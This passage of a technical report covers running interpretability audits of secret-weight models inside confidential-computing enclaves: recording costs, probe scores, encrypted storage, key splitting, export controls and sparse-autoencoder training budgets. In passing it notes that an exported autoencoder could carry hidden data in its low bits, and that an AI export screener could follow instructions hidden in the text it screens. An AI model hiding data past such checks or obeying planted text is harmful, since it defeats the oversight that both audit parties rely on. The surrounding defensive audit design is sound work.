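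On an H100, with seven recording points in every layer, this method slowed the model by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and splitting it over two or four GPUs did not raise the overhead. That is encouraging, but a trillion-parameter mixture of experts would be a much harder test.

Yu and colleagues also tested 325 recording points, including full attention patterns, which produced data faster than the link could carry it. Prefill took roughly seven to eight times as long, and a larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. In confidential mode the link is about a fifth as fast, so the slowdown would begin at about a fifth of the data rate. Their system can drop some requests from the recording to keep the model running. That may be acceptable for monitoring, but it could bias a dataset if the dropped requests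 differ from the recorded ones.

The way the GPU signals that a copy is finished would need checking before the design is used in an enclave. The GPU does this by writing to memory that the CPU can read directly, and confidential mode does not allow that kind of sharing with a confidential VM's private memory. The recording operation should be unaffected.

Recording can also change the model's output slightly. A recording point forces the GPU to write out a number that it might otherwise have kept at higher precision while combining two steps. Yu and colleagues found that recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, while recording two of the vectors used in attention caused small differences at 16-bit precision. This is another reason to prefer the residual stream when an evaluation must describe the model exactly as its owner runs it.

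### Keeping scores instead of activations

Many studies do not need to keep activations at all. A probe turns each vector into a single score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the probe's vector of 7,168 numbers, and b is a constant. Once the program has the score, it can throw the activation away. For the example model, this reduces 14,336 bytes to 4, a factor of 3,584.

Take the earlier example of 5,000 reasoning answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in all.

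| What researchers keep | Calculated volume |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 61 layers | 44 TB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 717 GB |
| A probe's score for every token, at each of 61 layers | 12 GB |
| Residual stream at one layer, only for the 1% of tokens with the highest scores | 7.2 GB |
| Three probes' scores for every token, at one layer | 600 MB |
| One probe's score for every token, at one layer | 200 MB |
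| One average score per answer | 20 KB |

How much this helps with the slow link depends on where the program calculates the score. vLLM-Lens sends the full activations to the CPU side and returns them with the answer. In its lie-detection example, the probe runs after that. This saves disk space, but every vector still crosses the encrypted link. If the probe ran on the GPU, the example model at 14,000 tokens per second would send 56 KB of scores per second instead of 200 MB of activations. The calculation is tiny compared with the model's work and uses only standard operations, so it could also run inside a CUDA graph. No one has published a test of this in an enclave.

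IBM's *vLLM Hook*, another plugin for recording from vLLM, has a simpler option that keeps only the last token's activation. IBM reports that with this option the delay does not depend on the prompt's length. The last token's activation is enough for a probe that classifies a whole prompt, but not for a probe meant to detect a brief lie in the middle of a long answer. The plugin may be a poor choice for heavier recording. When Yu and colleagues used it to record every layer, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as with plain vLLM, because each hook waited until its activations had been copied. IBM's documentation also lists an asynchronous save option, which might be faster on an ordinary machine.

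Steering produces even less data. The researcher sends one 14 KB vector to the GPUs and stores only the text the model writes. Steering does take repeated runs, because the right strength is hard to predict. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes steering the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Steering failed when it began at the start of the model's reasoning, and worked only when it began after the model had written its usual opening phrase. With some features, steering too strongly made the model return to its original behaviour, so a test at a single high strength could have missed the effect.

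Testing 400 prompts at ten steering strengths, with 1,000-token answers, would produce only about 16 MB of text, but the model would have to generate 4 million tokens in decode, where eager mode in an enclave is slowest. A possible fix is to keep the steering vector at a fixed place in GPU memory and make its addition part of the graph, so researchers can change the vector between passes without recording the graph again. SGLang already updates other graph inputs this way, but steering by this method is untested in confidential mode.

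An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activation as part of its input and answer questions about it. In the example in vLLM-Lens's documentation, the model first reads a prompt while a hook records the residual stream. The program then inserts one recorded vector at a marked position in a second prompt, which contains the question. The model answers this prompt in at most 50 tokens, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes it act as the oracle. The answer takes up about 200 bytes, compared with 14 KB for the vector.

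Oracles save storage but take a lot of computation. Asking one question about each of the 5,000 answers would take up to 250,000 generated tokens, which is manageable, but asking about every token in those answers would take 2.5 billion. It makes more sense to run a probe, which takes little computation, on every token and use the oracle only on the tokens with the highest scores.

Discarding activations makes it harder to check a surprising result. If a probe responds to a text's topic rather than to lying, researchers can't correct its stored scores or run a better probe on the discarded activations. Keeping the text solves most of this problem, because 50 million tokens take up only 200 MB and researchers can run them through the model again in about an hour at Goodfire's rate. For answers written under steering, they also need to save the steering vector, its strength and the positions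 where they applied it, or the second run would produce different activations.

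## Storing activations under encryption and deciding what may leave

Researchers can run the texts through the model again for a study of 50 million tokens, but an autoencoder needs billions, and at that scale they usually have to store the activations on disk. The host normally controls that disk, so the enclave has to encrypt everything before sending it out.

### How a write reaches the disk

Suppose a recording program has just compressed a batch of activations in the confidential VM's memory. Writing the batch to disk takes four steps:

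1. The program passes the batch to the VM's operating system as part of a file.
2. dm-crypt, the disk-encryption layer in Linux, encrypts the data in small blocks called sectors, using a key held in the VM's memory. LUKS, the usual format for such disks, keeps a copy of this key on the disk, locked with a second key that has to come from elsewhere.
3. The kernel copies the encrypted data into SWIOTLB, a bounce buffer that Linux uses for virtual disks and network cards.
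4. The host reads the buffer and writes the data to its own storage.

The VM must encrypt activations before they enter the buffer, because the buffer's memory is unencrypted so that the host can read it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* explains. Without dm-crypt, the activations would reach the host in readable form, even if the VM's memory encryption worked perfectly. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) accordingly describes confidential computing as a complement to disk and network encryption.

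Encrypting activations for the disk takes little CPU time. dm-crypt normally uses the same cipher as the GPU link, though in a different mode. If it runs at close to the 13.9 GB/s per core that Asad and Grunseid measured, encrypting one layer of the example model (0.2 GB/s) would take about 1.5% of a core, and encrypting all 61 layers (12.2 GB/s) would take almost 90%. Compression usually takes far more CPU time than encryption.

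The speed of the whole path is harder to predict. Asad and Grunseid's benchmark covers the GPU link, GPU commands and NVLink but not disks, so it doesn't show how much slower a disk is in a TDX VM, and results for SEV-SNP could differ. A team can measure the slowdown by writing a few terabytes with and without confidential mode, and then with and without dm-crypt. The test has to write more data than fits in the VM's memory, or the result will partly reflect memory speed.

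On an ordinary server, GPUDirect Storage avoids most of these steps by letting a drive exchange data directly with GPU memory. Confidential mode should block this route for the same reason it blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The route would also bypass dm-crypt, which runs on the CPU, so the activations would reach the drive unencrypted unless the GPU encrypted them.

### The size of the kernel's buffer

Linux originally used SWIOTLB for old devices that could reach only the first 4 GB of memory. Its default size is 64 MB. In a confidential VM, the kernel raises this to 6% of the VM's memory, up to a limit of 1 GB. Any VM with more than about 17 GB of memory therefore gets the same 1 GB, even one with 2 TB.

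The buffer has to hold the data that is on its way to storage at any moment:

data in the buffer = writing speed × time per write

If each write takes 10 ms, recording all 61 layers at 12.2 GB/s needs a 122 MB buffer. The 64 MB default would limit recording to 6.4 GB/s, while 1 GB leaves plenty of room. The buffer can still fill up if the storage stalls or if several disks and network cards share it, and the VM then slows down or reports disk errors. The kernel prints the buffer's size at startup.

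Making the buffer much larger is hard on Intel and AMD machines because Linux places it in the first 4 GB of memory. *x86/pci-dma* (Miao, 2026) proposes a kernel change to remove that restriction, arguing that the restriction slows confidential VMs with fast network cards or several GPUs. The argument holds for network cards but not for NVIDIA's GPUs, which do not use this buffer.

### Releasing the disk key

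To read its disk after a restart, an enclave needs a key service like the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Trask and colleagues explain how the service can send the disk key safely. At start-up, the enclave creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The service checks the report and encrypts the disk key with that public key, so only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt it. Otherwise, the host could present a genuine report from one machine and collect the disk key on another.

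Someone has to run the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the platform operator, who runs the storage, must never see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The supplier of the confidential-computing software must ensure that key release follows the rules, but should not hold production model keys unless it explicitly operates a trusted key-release service.

NVIDIA's rules deal with a model owner's secrets. Stored activations contain secrets of two parties, since they reveal something about the owner's model and something about the auditor's prompts. A study could therefore split the key:

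disk key = owner's share XOR auditor's share

Each share is a random number as long as the key, and the enclave recovers the key by XORing the two shares bit by bit. A party with only one share learns nothing about the key and cannot read the disk alone, but either party can block access by withholding its share.

Key release also slows software updates. A security patch during a month-long study changes the hashes in the attestation report, and the key service will not release keys to the patched enclave until both parties have approved the new hashes. The attestation check may also depend on one of the parties. In the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, although Google also owned the model. If the auditor's share had depended on that check, the auditor would have been trusting the model's owner to confirm that the enclave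 was genuine. ANSSI wants providers to develop open protocols for attestation and for delivering secrets, which would make it easier for an auditor to use its own verifier.

### Tampering and old data

Encryption stops the host from reading the disk, but the host can still change it. dm-crypt's usual mode keeps each sector the same size, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. If the host alters part of a sector, the VM decrypts that part into random values and reports no error. The smallest change affects 16 bytes, or eight of the 7,168 numbers in a vector. Such a change would be easy to miss, but one very large value among the eight could disturb an autoencoder's training.

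Another Linux layer, dm-integrity, adds a tag to every sector. With 4,096-byte sectors, 32-byte tags take up less than 1% of the disk. The default journal is a bigger drawback because it writes everything twice, roughly halving write speed. Researchers write activation files once and never edit them, so they can turn the journal off and record a file again if a crash damages it.

Tags do not stop the host from returning old data, because an old copy of a sector passes every check if its old tag comes with it. Suppose the model's owner also runs the server, and the enclave has recorded activations from an early version of the model and later overwritten them with activations from the final version. The owner could put the old sectors back, and the auditor would unknowingly study the early version.

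To prevent this, the enclave can hash each finished file and keep a list of the hashes. With 1 GB files and 32-byte hashes, the list takes about 1 MB for 33 TB of files and 32 MB for 1 PB. At the end of each session, the enclave hashes the whole list and sends that single hash to both parties. After a restart, they return it with their key shares, and the enclave checks that the disk matches. If the hash were stored only on the disk, the host could restore an old version of it along with the old files.

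### Local drives, network volumes and object storage

The next table compares the time needed for a 33 TB collection, the size of Goodfire's, with the time needed for a 1 PB collection. The speeds are assumed round numbers for a single machine and don't include any slowdown from confidential mode.

| Storage | Assumed speed | 33 TB | 1 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local NVMe drives, writing | 10 GB/s | 55 minutes | 28 hours |
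| Local NVMe drives, reading | 20 GB/s | 28 minutes | 14 hours |
| Network volume, writing or reading | 1 GB/s | 9 hours | 12 days |
| Object storage, writing or reading | 5 GB/s | 1.8 hours | 2.3 days |

All three can keep up with a recording of one layer, because a single node takes about 60 hours to produce the 33 TB, which is only 0.15 GB/s. Recording every layer is more demanding. The example model can process about 1.1 billion tokens in 23 hours, and their activations at every layer fill a petabyte. Local drives would fall slightly behind at the assumed speed. A network volume would take 12 days to store the data, and the model would be idle for most of that time.

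Local drives have the least room. NVIDIA's DGX H200 server comes with eight 3.84 TB data drives, about 31 TB in total, so even the 33 TB collection would not fit. A network volume appears to the VM as an ordinary disk, so dm-crypt works on it unchanged, and the volume keeps its contents when the VM stops.

Object storage has no practical size limit, and several enclaves can read from it at once. It stores whole files rather than sectors, so the recording program has to encrypt each file before uploading it. Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes models, encrypts its customers' data this way with AES-256-GCM. This cipher adds a tag to detect changes, so a program that uses it doesn't need dm-integrity. Object storage with several machines writing at once is the most realistic choice for a petabyte, but local drives are faster for repeatedly reading 33 TB if the server has enough of them.

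Encryption leaves the size of the data visible. Someone who knows that a study recorded 3 billion tokens at one layer and sees 43 TB of files can calculate that each token takes 14,336 bytes, which points to a width of 7,168 at two bytes per value. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that owners can regard even the size of a model's weights as highly sensitive. If the auditor pays for the enclave, the storage bill alone might reveal the size of the data. Reserving a fixed amount of space in advance and filling the unused part with random data hides the true size.

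### Restarts, lost keys and deletion

Cloud providers often erase a machine's local drives when its VM stops, so a crash in the last hour of recording could destroy 60 hours of a single node's work. One of the parties could also stop the VM deliberately. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, the party that launches and pays for the enclave has no special power except to turn it off. Copying each finished file to permanent storage limits the loss to a few minutes of recording, and at 0.15 GB/s it adds little network traffic.

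Losing the key is worse than losing a drive, because it makes every copy unreadable. If the key is split between two parties, either can cause this by losing its share, so both should back up their shares. It may be impossible to record the activations again if the study used a test version of the model that the owner has since deleted.

The same property makes deletion simple, because destroying the key makes all copies useless at once. Overwriting 33 TB is weak evidence of deletion, since the host may have kept a copy. Fireworks AI gives its customers this kind of control by encrypting each data key with a key that the customer manages and storing only the encrypted version. Once the customer revokes their key, the data becomes unreadable after a delay of up to about five minutes, which is how long the service keeps unlocked keys.

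With a split key, the owner can guarantee deletion without trusting the auditor, because destroying one share is enough. The enclave has to shut down first, since its memory still holds the complete key. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms against model theft, including data destruction. But nobody can recheck a disputed finding after the data is gone, so the parties should agree before the study how long to keep it.

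### Why raw activations stay inside

Model owners have three reasons to keep raw activations inside the enclave. The first is that activations can reveal the model's architecture, including its width, its number of layers and, through the router's choices, its number of experts. A company that has not published these details may regard them as trade secrets, small as they are.

Activations can also help someone copy the model. A rival that trains its own model on another model's text learns from one chosen token at a time. With activations, it could also train its model to match thousands of numbers at each token. Recordings of a layer's inputs and outputs are enough to train an imitation of that layer, which is how researchers make transcoders. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which outsiders extracted part of a production language model, and recommend that contracts forbid "distillation-style"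 logging during an evaluation.

Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for both model theft and accidental exposure. Their category includes the weights, and their main concern about theft is that someone takes the weights directly, so the rating is weaker evidence about the risk from access to activations alone. They describe their ratings as indicative and based them on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

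The third danger is that activations can reveal the text. An activation has to carry information about the words that produced it, or the model could not use it to continue them. Anthropic's tools for putting activations into words and the activation oracles described earlier both depend on this. Anyone who has the model can also try possible words one by one until the model produces a matching vector. The owner always has the model and could recover an auditor's secret test prompts this way, so the auditor has as much reason as the owner to protect the activations.

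### Controls on what leaves

*C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential programs, encrypts all outgoing traffic and sends it only to verified destinations. This restricts who receives data but not what they receive, so an audit also needs rules about what content may leave.

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, built a system with such rules for people who write code interactively on data that they are not allowed to see. It divides the enclave into two parts. The researcher works in one of them with ordinary tools such as PyTorch, but the variables there are only references. The data stays in the other part, which carries out the operations and gives every result one of five labels:

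| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Raw data, which must stay inside |
| T | Data that still needs masking or anonymising |
| A | Intermediate results that still need averaging |
| N | Averages that still need random noise |
| L | Results that may leave |

A result takes the most sensitive label among its inputs, so adding a harmless number to an activation labeled H gives a result that is also labeled H. Only functions that the parties have approved in advance can lower a label. Results leave through a single exit where they are checked, and the system disables all other network connections and file access. It also produces a proof that every operation followed the rules without revealing the researcher's code, which would suit auditors who want to keep their methods private.

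On a server with one H100, Bing and colleagues found that the controls slowed the fine-tuning of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by about 4.5% on 1,000 examples and 0.9% on 10,000, and slowed data analysis by less than 17%. They compared this with the same work in an enclave without the controls, so the figures exclude the slowdown from the enclave itself. The design would need some changes for interpretability because it protects one data owner from one researcher. In an audit, the activations contain secrets of both sides, and each side would need its own labels.

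Approved functions work best alongside other limits, because a researcher could call a harmless function thousands of times and piece together something sensitive. The simplest limit is a cap on export volume. At 100 MB a day, exporting the example model's 594 GB of weights would take 16 years. A cap doesn't protect small secrets, such as the model's width, which fits in two bytes. It can also slow legitimate work. One probe's scores for 50 million tokens take 200 MB, so the researcher would have to spread the export over two days or export averages instead.

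Averages hide individual texts, but two of them can expose one. If a researcher gets the average score of 400 prompts and then of the same prompts without the last, simple subtraction gives the last prompt's score:

last score = 400 × first average − 399 × second average

Random noise prevents this. In differential privacy, the standard method, a number called ε sets how much the results may reveal about any one text, and smaller values are stricter. For an average of n scores between 0 and 1, a common choice is noise with an average size of:

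noise = 1 / (n × ε)

At ε = 1, the noise is only 0.0025 with 400 prompts but 0.1 with ten, which is enough to hide many real effects. Every further question uses up part of the allowance. If the researcher divides ε = 1 equally among 100 questions about the 400 prompts, each answer carries noise of 0.25 and is nearly worthless. The noise protects only the texts. A fact about the model that shows up in every text survives the averaging and the noise, so the owner needs other safeguards for the model.

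Human review catches problems that the rules miss, but it takes time. Trask and colleagues name code review and legal agreements as the main obstacle to double-blind evaluations, ahead of computing costs. These delays would slow interpretability work more than benchmarking, because researchers use each result to choose the next question. If every export takes a working day to review, 30 successive questions take six weeks. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open language model inside an enclave to make checks that both parties have agreed on. Such a model could screen exports within minutes. It could also make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in the text it screens, so human reviewers would still have to see the doubtful cases.

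| Control | What it prevents | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Exports of a kind that nobody has agreed to | A new type of analysis has to wait for approval |
| Volume cap | Copying weights or activations in bulk | Detailed results may not fit |
| Averaging | Exposure of single texts | Rare but important cases disappear |
| Noise | Working out one text from several averages | Small samples and repeated questions become unreliable |
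| Human review | Leaks that fixed rules miss | Days of waiting |

### What one study could export

The table below is for a hypothetical study of the 5,000 reasoning answers from the earlier example, which total 50 million tokens. The researchers use one probe and an autoencoder with 131,072 features, 64 of them active at each token. The sizes are calculated, and the last column is a suggestion for a cautious owner.

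| Possible export | Size | What it reveals | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's average score for each answer | 20 KB | How the model behaved | Release |
| Frequency, average and maximum of every feature | 1.6 MB | How much the model uses each feature | Release after review |
| Locations of the 20 strongest examples of each feature | 21 MB | What each feature responds to | Release if the texts are public |
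| The probe itself | 14 KB | The model's width and one internal direction | Release only if the width is public |
| The trained autoencoder | 3.8 GB | The width and thousands of internal directions | Decide separately |
| All active features at every token | 19 GB | Most of what the activations contain | Keep inside |
| Raw activations at one layer | 717 GB | Everything recorded at that layer | Keep inside |

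The first three items would support most of a published audit. They show how often a suspicious feature was active, in what kind of text, and whether the probe's scores rose at the same time. None of them depends on the model's width, because the researchers choose the number of features.

An export's size is a poor guide to its sensitivity. The probe is a hundred times smaller than the feature statistics but reveals more about the architecture. Reviewers also have to consider exports together, because the list of active features is hard to interpret without the autoencoder, but anyone who has both can rebuild an approximate copy of every activation.

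### Whether a trained autoencoder may leave

Hurel and colleagues do not mention tools trained on a model's internals in their recommended controls, so the owner and the auditor would have to decide themselves whether such tools may leave the enclave. Public autoencoders such as those of Gemma Scope are a weak precedent, because anyone can already download the models they were trained on.

An owner has good reasons to keep a trained autoencoder inside the enclave. Its shape reveals the model's width, and its features map the concepts the model uses, which could help a thief who already has the weights to find and remove safety behaviour. The file could also carry hidden data in the last four bits of each 16-bit number, with little effect on how the autoencoder works. With 1.88 billion numbers, that provides room for 940 MB, which is a tiny part of the example model's weights but far more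 than a 100 MB cap would allow. Keeping trained tools inside also has a commercial precedent. According to Tinfoil, the models that Workshop Labs fine-tunes in enclaves never leave them, although the aim there is to protect customers' data.

The auditor's findings depend on the autoencoder, so outsiders have trouble checking them if they cannot examine it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and third parties may find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. If the autoencoder cannot leave the enclave, part of that problem remains, because the public has to trust the auditor's account of what each feature means.

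An autoencoder is of limited use outside the enclave because it needs the model's activations as input. Outsiders could compare its features with those of other models, but they could not repeat the study. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires lasting access to the same model. A promise to keep both the model and the autoencoder available in an enclave is therefore more useful to an auditor than a copy of the autoencoder. The enclave can publish the autoencoder's hash so that a second auditor can later confirm they are using the same autoencoder.

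Keeping the autoencoder inside the enclave is the better default for a model with secret weights, provided the owner can't delete it before the agreed date. If the owner allows an export, the researchers should train the autoencoder only on public text, so that it can't contain traces of private prompts, and round its parameters to fewer bits to leave less room for hidden data. Exporting a transcoder calls for more caution because it is built to imitate part of the model, which is closer to what a ban on distillation is meant to prevent.

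## Training sparse autoencoders: store, replay or recompute

If a trained autoencoder must stay inside the enclave, researchers must train it there too. They can store every activation before training starts, generate activations during training, or store a smaller set and train on it several times. Reusing a smaller set is usually best for a trillion-parameter model, because running the model takes far more GPU time than training the autoencoder.

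### Why loading the data is the slow part

A sparse autoencoder has only two layers, which turn an activation x into feature strengths f and then into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make a loss as small as possible. Lieberum and colleagues used this one for Gemma Scope:

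loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activation, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. He and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, which removes the need for a penalty.

Because each activation needs so little computation, the hardware processes activations quickly. Lieberum and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, and each batch of 4,096 activations took 45 ms. That is about 91,000 activations per second, or 1.3 GB/s, which is consistent with their report that a single autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads.

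The example model's activations are also 14,336 bytes each, because they are twice as wide but use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Training an autoencoder with 131,072 features takes about 11 billion operations per activation, six for each of its 1.88 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid measured 550 trillion operations per second on each B200 while training a language model in confidential mode. At that speed, one GPU would train on about 49,000 activations per second and read 0.7 GB/s. Eight GPUs training the same autoencoder would read a total of 5.6 GB/s.

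The encrypted CPU-GPU link can usually deliver activations faster than training uses them. A batch of 4,096 activations takes 6 ms to copy at 10 GB/s, while the training step takes 84 ms. An autoencoder with only 16,384 features takes about 10 ms per step, but copying the batch takes 12 ms if the activations are in 32-bit, so the GPU has to wait. Lieberum and colleagues also found that small autoencoders spent more time on copying than on training on unprotected hardware. As with recording, the copies should run in their own thread.

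The model produces activations much more slowly than the link can carry them. At Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, each GPU produces 1,750 activations per second, so producing an activation takes roughly 28 times as much GPU time as training on it once. The production and training speeds come from different machines, but using each activation only once would be wasteful even if the ratio were half as large.

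### Storing everything

Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations before training. Their pipeline worked like this:

1. The model reads the whole training text once.
2. The program shuffles the activations in groups of about a million and writes them to disk in files of 10 to 20 GiB. Without shuffling, a batch would contain many neighbouring tokens, whose activations tend to be similar.
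3. Several data servers each read their own part of the files and keep a supply of batches ready in memory.
4. The training jobs request batches from the servers, which keep replacing the oldest batches with new ones. If a job falls behind, the servers can go through the data again to supply what it missed.

Because the jobs share these servers, one disk read can supply many autoencoders for the same layer, for example when researchers compare several values of λ. The jobs may then receive different data in a different order, which Lieberum and colleagues accepted to gain speed.

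They also found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure, and they worked with models of up to 27 billion parameters. The advantage should be at least as large for the example model, since its vectors are only twice as wide as Gemma 2 9B's but the model takes much more computation to run.

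In an enclave, this method needs the most disk space, 43 TB for one layer over 3 billion tokens. At the storage speeds assumed earlier, a network volume reading 1 GB/s could supply one GPU but not eight training a single autoencoder, which would need local drives or several object-storage readers. Eight GPUs each training a different autoencoder on the same batches need only 0.7 GB/s from the disk, although the CPU has to encrypt a separate copy for each GPU's link. GPU memory is not a constraint, because the model can be unloaded after recording.

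### Producing activations during training

He and colleagues did not have the storage for this, so they trained all 256 of their Llama Scope autoencoders on activations that they produced as they went:

1. The language model reads text and fills a buffer with activations.
2. When the buffer is full, the model pauses and the autoencoder trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order.
3. When training has used half of the buffer, the model refills it.
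4. The program shuffles the old and new activations together, and training continues.

He et al. put a full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on every GPU and divided the autoencoder among the GPUs. Each GPU filled its own buffer, and the GPUs combined their samples into one batch. The method also works on a single A100. They estimate that saving the activations before training would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 MB/s.

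This method suits an enclave in one respect, because nothing has to cross the encrypted link or reach the disk. The study therefore needs no disk key and leaves no stored activations to delete. The example model needs all eight GPUs, but if they are H200s, the recording setup described earlier still leaves 416 GB free across them. A buffer of one million activations takes only 14 GB.

The drawback is how long the model has to run. Training on 1.28 billion activations would keep the example model busy for 25 hours, although one B200 could train the autoencoder itself in about seven. A second autoencoder for the same layer would take another 25 hours unless it trained alongside the first. He et al. had this problem when they trained two dictionary sizes at each position. Lieberum et al. consider the method a good choice when disk space or speed is limited, or when researchers know all the training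 settings in advance, which they rarely do for a model that nobody outside the company has studied.

### Storing a smaller buffer and replaying it

Koriagin and colleagues tested how many different activations an autoencoder needs when the amount of training stays the same. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, one for each combination of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight buffer sizes. The budget counts every activation shown to the autoencoder, including repeats. The largest buffers held enough activations to fill the budget without repeats, and the smallest held 1/128 as many, so each activation was used 128 times.

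Their main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the autoencoder reproduces. It rose quickly with buffer size at first, then levelled off. With 16,000 features and a budget of 128 million, for example, it was 0.580 for a buffer of one million activations and 0.639 with no repeats. They counted a buffer as large enough if its explained variance was within 0.005 of the best result for the same dictionary and budget.

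The table shows the smallest buffers that met this standard at the largest budget, 1.28 billion. The last two columns apply the same numbers of activations to the example model, using the free memory calculated earlier.

| Features | Buffer | Passes | Llama-3.1 8B | Example model | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 152.6 GiB | 287 GB | GPU memory of either machine, next to the model |
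| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB | 573 GB | Eight B200s next to the model, or eight H200s without it |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB | 1.15 TB | Eight B200s without the model |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB | 2.3 TB | Disk |

Storing a fresh activation for every step would have taken 9.54 TiB for Llama, so replay reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Doubling the number of features doubled the buffer size needed. Longer training usually didn't increase it, provided the training budget was already large for the dictionary's size. For example, the 16,000-feature autoencoder needed 20 million activations whether the training budget was 640 million or 1.28 billion.

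The main benefit for the enclave is that a small buffer can stay in GPU memory, so the activations never cross the encrypted link or reach the disk. The model can also stop after producing them. The example model takes about 24 minutes to produce 20 million activations.

### The replay formula

Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on training language models with repeated text. It converts a replayed buffer into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

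N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations in the buffer, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* describes how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is worth almost as much as a fresh activation. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U × (1 + R*), so further passes add almost nothing.

A second formula predicts the explained variance for a dictionary of size D:

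EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

The first number is the estimated ceiling for this model and layer. The second term is the loss from having too few features, and the third is the loss from having too little data. R* also depends on the dictionary:

R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

Doubling the number of features therefore reduces R* by about 31%, so larger dictionaries benefit less from each repeat. The constants match the published results if D is measured in thousands of features and N_eff in millions of activations.

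For 128,000 features, R* is about 8. Using a buffer of 160 million activations eight times gives R = 7 and an N_eff of about 910 million. The 1.28 billion training examples therefore train the autoencoder about as well as 71% as many fresh ones would, but the formula predicts that explained variance will fall by less than 0.003 because the curve is already nearly flat.

The formula's typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance of 0.005 used to choose the buffers. It gave the right buffer size in six of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, and a size twice as large as necessary in the other six. A short trial with two or three buffer sizes is a safer way to choose one for a new model.

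### How far the result can be trusted

Koriagin and colleagues found the same levelling-off at an early and a late layer of Llama and in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A dictionary of 32,000 features needed 40 million activations with each of three ways of selecting active features. With the same dictionary and half the budget of the table above, training on Python code also took 40 million activations, but training on mathematical text took 80 million.

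In a separate test by Yeung on GPT-2, replaying activations did not make the learned features less stable. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 33.3% of their features after about five passes over 20 million activations, and 33.4% after one pass over 98.5 million fresh ones.

Other measures of quality are less reassuring. Larger buffers did not steadily reduce feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific one activates instead. Absorption got worse for the 32,000- and 64,000-feature dictionaries. For those two dictionaries, the scores for how well a language model could explain the features came close to their best only at 160 million activations, although the remaining differences were small.

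The main results also come from single runs of one model with a fixed number of active features, so it is unclear how much they would vary with the random seed. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the buffer for most dictionaries at the 640 million budget. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

Rare features are a bigger concern for a safety study. If a feature appears in a share p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer misses it completely is:

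(1 − p)^U

If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, the chance that the buffer contains no example of it is 82% with 20 million activations, 20% with 160 million and practically zero with 1.28 billion. Missing the feature would barely change explained variance, because so few tokens depend on it. The true risk is probably higher, because tokens in real text are not independent and an autoencoder needs many examples to learn a feature. Researchers looking for signs of a behaviour such as deception should add text chosen to bring it out to the buffer.

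### A million features for the example model

At the 1.28 billion budget, all four dictionaries needed about 1,200 different activations per feature. Applying that ratio to a million features gives:

1,048,576 × 1,220 ≈ 1.3 billion activations

1.3 billion × 14,336 bytes ≈ 18 TB

The example model would take about 25 hours to produce them. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-feature autoencoders on 16 billion tokens, whose activations would fill 229 TB at the example model's width. If the ratio held, replay would cut that to less than a twelfth.

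This estimate is far outside the tested range. The dictionary is eight times larger than any in the study, and the model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest one tested. The study tested buffer sizes that were each double the last, so even within its range the ratio could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,200 activations per feature. The larger model may also need more varied text. For a million features, the replay formula gives an R* of 2.7, which would make long replay much less useful. It still predicts that 1.3 billion activations come within 0.005 of 16 billion fresh ones, but this only weakly supports the estimate because the formula comes from the same 96 runs.

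A team could reduce the risk by recording in stages. It could store 5 TB, train smaller autoencoders on a quarter, half and all of it, and record more only if the results were still improving.

The next table compares the three methods for an autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on 1.28 billion activations from one layer of the example model.

| | Store everything | Produce during training | Store and replay |
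|---|---|---|---|
| Time the model runs | 25 hours | 25 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Disk space | 18 TB | None | 2.3 TB |
| Data sent from GPU to CPU | 18 TB | None | 2.3 TB |
| Data sent back for training | 18 TB | None | 18 TB over eight passes |
| GPU memory | Free for training once recording ends | Shared by the model, the buffer and the autoencoder | Free for training once recording ends |
| Model time for a second autoencoder | None | 25 hours | None |

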